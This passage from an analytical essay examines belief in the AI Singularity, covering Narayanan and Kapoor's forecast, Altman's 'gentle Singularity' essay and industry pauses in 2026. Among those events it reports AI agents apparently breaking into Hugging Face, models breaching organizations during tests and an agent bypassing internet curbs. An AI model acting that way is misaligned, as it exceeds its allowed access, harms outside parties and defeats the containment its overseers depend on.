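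Narayanan and Kapoor say that their thesis is a description of present AI, a prediction, and a recommendation about how to treat it. A good recommendation can make the prediction seem better supported than it is, but people may fail to keep AI under control even if they should. Believing the prediction can also affect whether it comes true. Companies that expect AI to remain a tool may insist on human supervision, which would help keep it one, or they may neglect precautions they think are needed only in science fiction.

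Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast that AI will be a "normal" technology would be wrong if machines were doing most office work by 2030, or making important decisions that nobody could reverse. They favour policies that make society resilient, such as better defences against cyberattacks, because these would be useful even if their forecast failed. Many advocates of the Singularity could support those policies too.

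### Altman's "gentle" Singularity

Altman's June 2025 essay is a good place to look for the habit Lanier and Nordmann describe, because he runs a company that is trying to bring about the Singularity. Some sentences treat the future as settled, while others leave it open.

| Altman's words | Kind of claim |
|---|---|
| "the takeoff has started" | Says the event is already under way |
| Technological progress "will keep accelerating" | Asserts inevitability |
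| Intelligence and energy "are going to become wildly abundant" | Asserts inevitability |
| There will be "whole classes of jobs going away" | Asserts inevitability |
| "2027 may see the arrival of robots" that do tasks in the real world | Hedged |
| "If we can do a decade's worth of research in a year" | Conditional |
| "We do need to solve the safety issues" | Asks people to act |

The sentence about jobs is the best evidence for Lanier's complaint. Altman describes jobs going away as if this were a natural event, though employers will decide whom to dismiss and OpenAI will sell them the software. He does say that society should decide the broad limits on how people use AI, and that the conversation should start soon, but he doesn't ask whether society wants superintelligence. His plan is to make it safe first, then cheap and widely available.

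Altman is more careful about self-improvement than he is in his opening. He calls using AI to speed up AI research a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement, and writes that it "isn't the same thing" as a system rewriting its own code without help. Within about a week, Fortune (2025) had dropped this qualification, much as Nordmann would have predicted. It reported that, according to Altman, humanity had passed the point "at which AI begins to improve itself".

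Altman's essay is also meant to reassure. He expects people in the 2030s to go on loving their families and swimming in lakes, and thinks living through the change will probably feel "impressive but manageable". In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Altman is trying to convince readers that everything will be fine when, by default, it won't be. Mowshowitz takes superhuman AI at least as seriously as Altman does, but he thinks Altman's version of the story gives people too little reason to act.

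### What believers did in 2026

Some believers in the Singularity have asked for slower AI development, which counts against the claim that the belief makes people passive. In July 2026 the letter *Pacing the Frontier* called for a slower pace. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". He proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking global co-operation.

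The news agency ANI reported the reaction in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (September 2026). Anthropic made its commitment to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment. A promise alone is weak evidence against the charge that the companies use talk of safety to evade accountability, but if both give the evaluators real access, that will count against it.

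A halt in training is stronger evidence than a letter, because the company loses time and money. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the company paused some of its training for two weeks in the summer and kept its largest planned run of one kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). In late September OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.

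So believers can be cautious, but their belief may not be why they stopped. In July OpenAI had discovered that its AI agents had probably broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic had disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during badly configured tests. More than a year earlier, Altman had declared that the takeoff had started, and OpenAI had gone on training. The incidents explain the timing much better than the belief does. Any software company might suspend a product that had attacked someone else's computers, if only to avoid lawsuits and keep its customers.

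Amodei may also have a commercial motive for his proposal. If every company slows down together, the ones in front are more likely to stay there. We therefore can't tell from the leading companies' support how much they fear the technology, though this doesn't make the proposal insincere or wrong.

The pauses were also short. OpenAI began releasing its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September, six days after it restarted the large training run. The pauses show that companies can choose when to train a model, which counts against the claim that the pace is beyond human control. But such short pauses don't show that companies could hold back for years while rivals continued.

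Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, argued that the whole industry didn't need to slow down. He pointed to his own company's delay of a model, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026). President Trump also opposed a general slowdown. CBS News quoted him in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue* (September 2026) as saying that the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes".

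There is also evidence of haste. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, February 2026) reported that Anthropic had dropped a pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This resembles the reasoning of the two companies in the example, where each builds because it expects the other to. Belief in a coming superintelligence raises the stakes of such a race, but rivals also hurry to release phones and medicines, so haste alone doesn't show that the belief is a cause.

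Lanier's critique depends most on the claim that believing the story makes people resigned, which is also the claim with the least evidence. Resignation would be more likely among the public, or among officials who decide that regulation is pointless, than among the heads of AI companies, since people who have given up seldom run companies. Researchers could test for it by giving some readers Altman's essay as he wrote it, and others a version in which every "will" becomes "could, if companies and governments choose". They could then ask both groups whether they would support limits on AI, or write to a politician about it. If the first group was less willing to act, Lanier would have evidence that the language of inevitability makes people passive.
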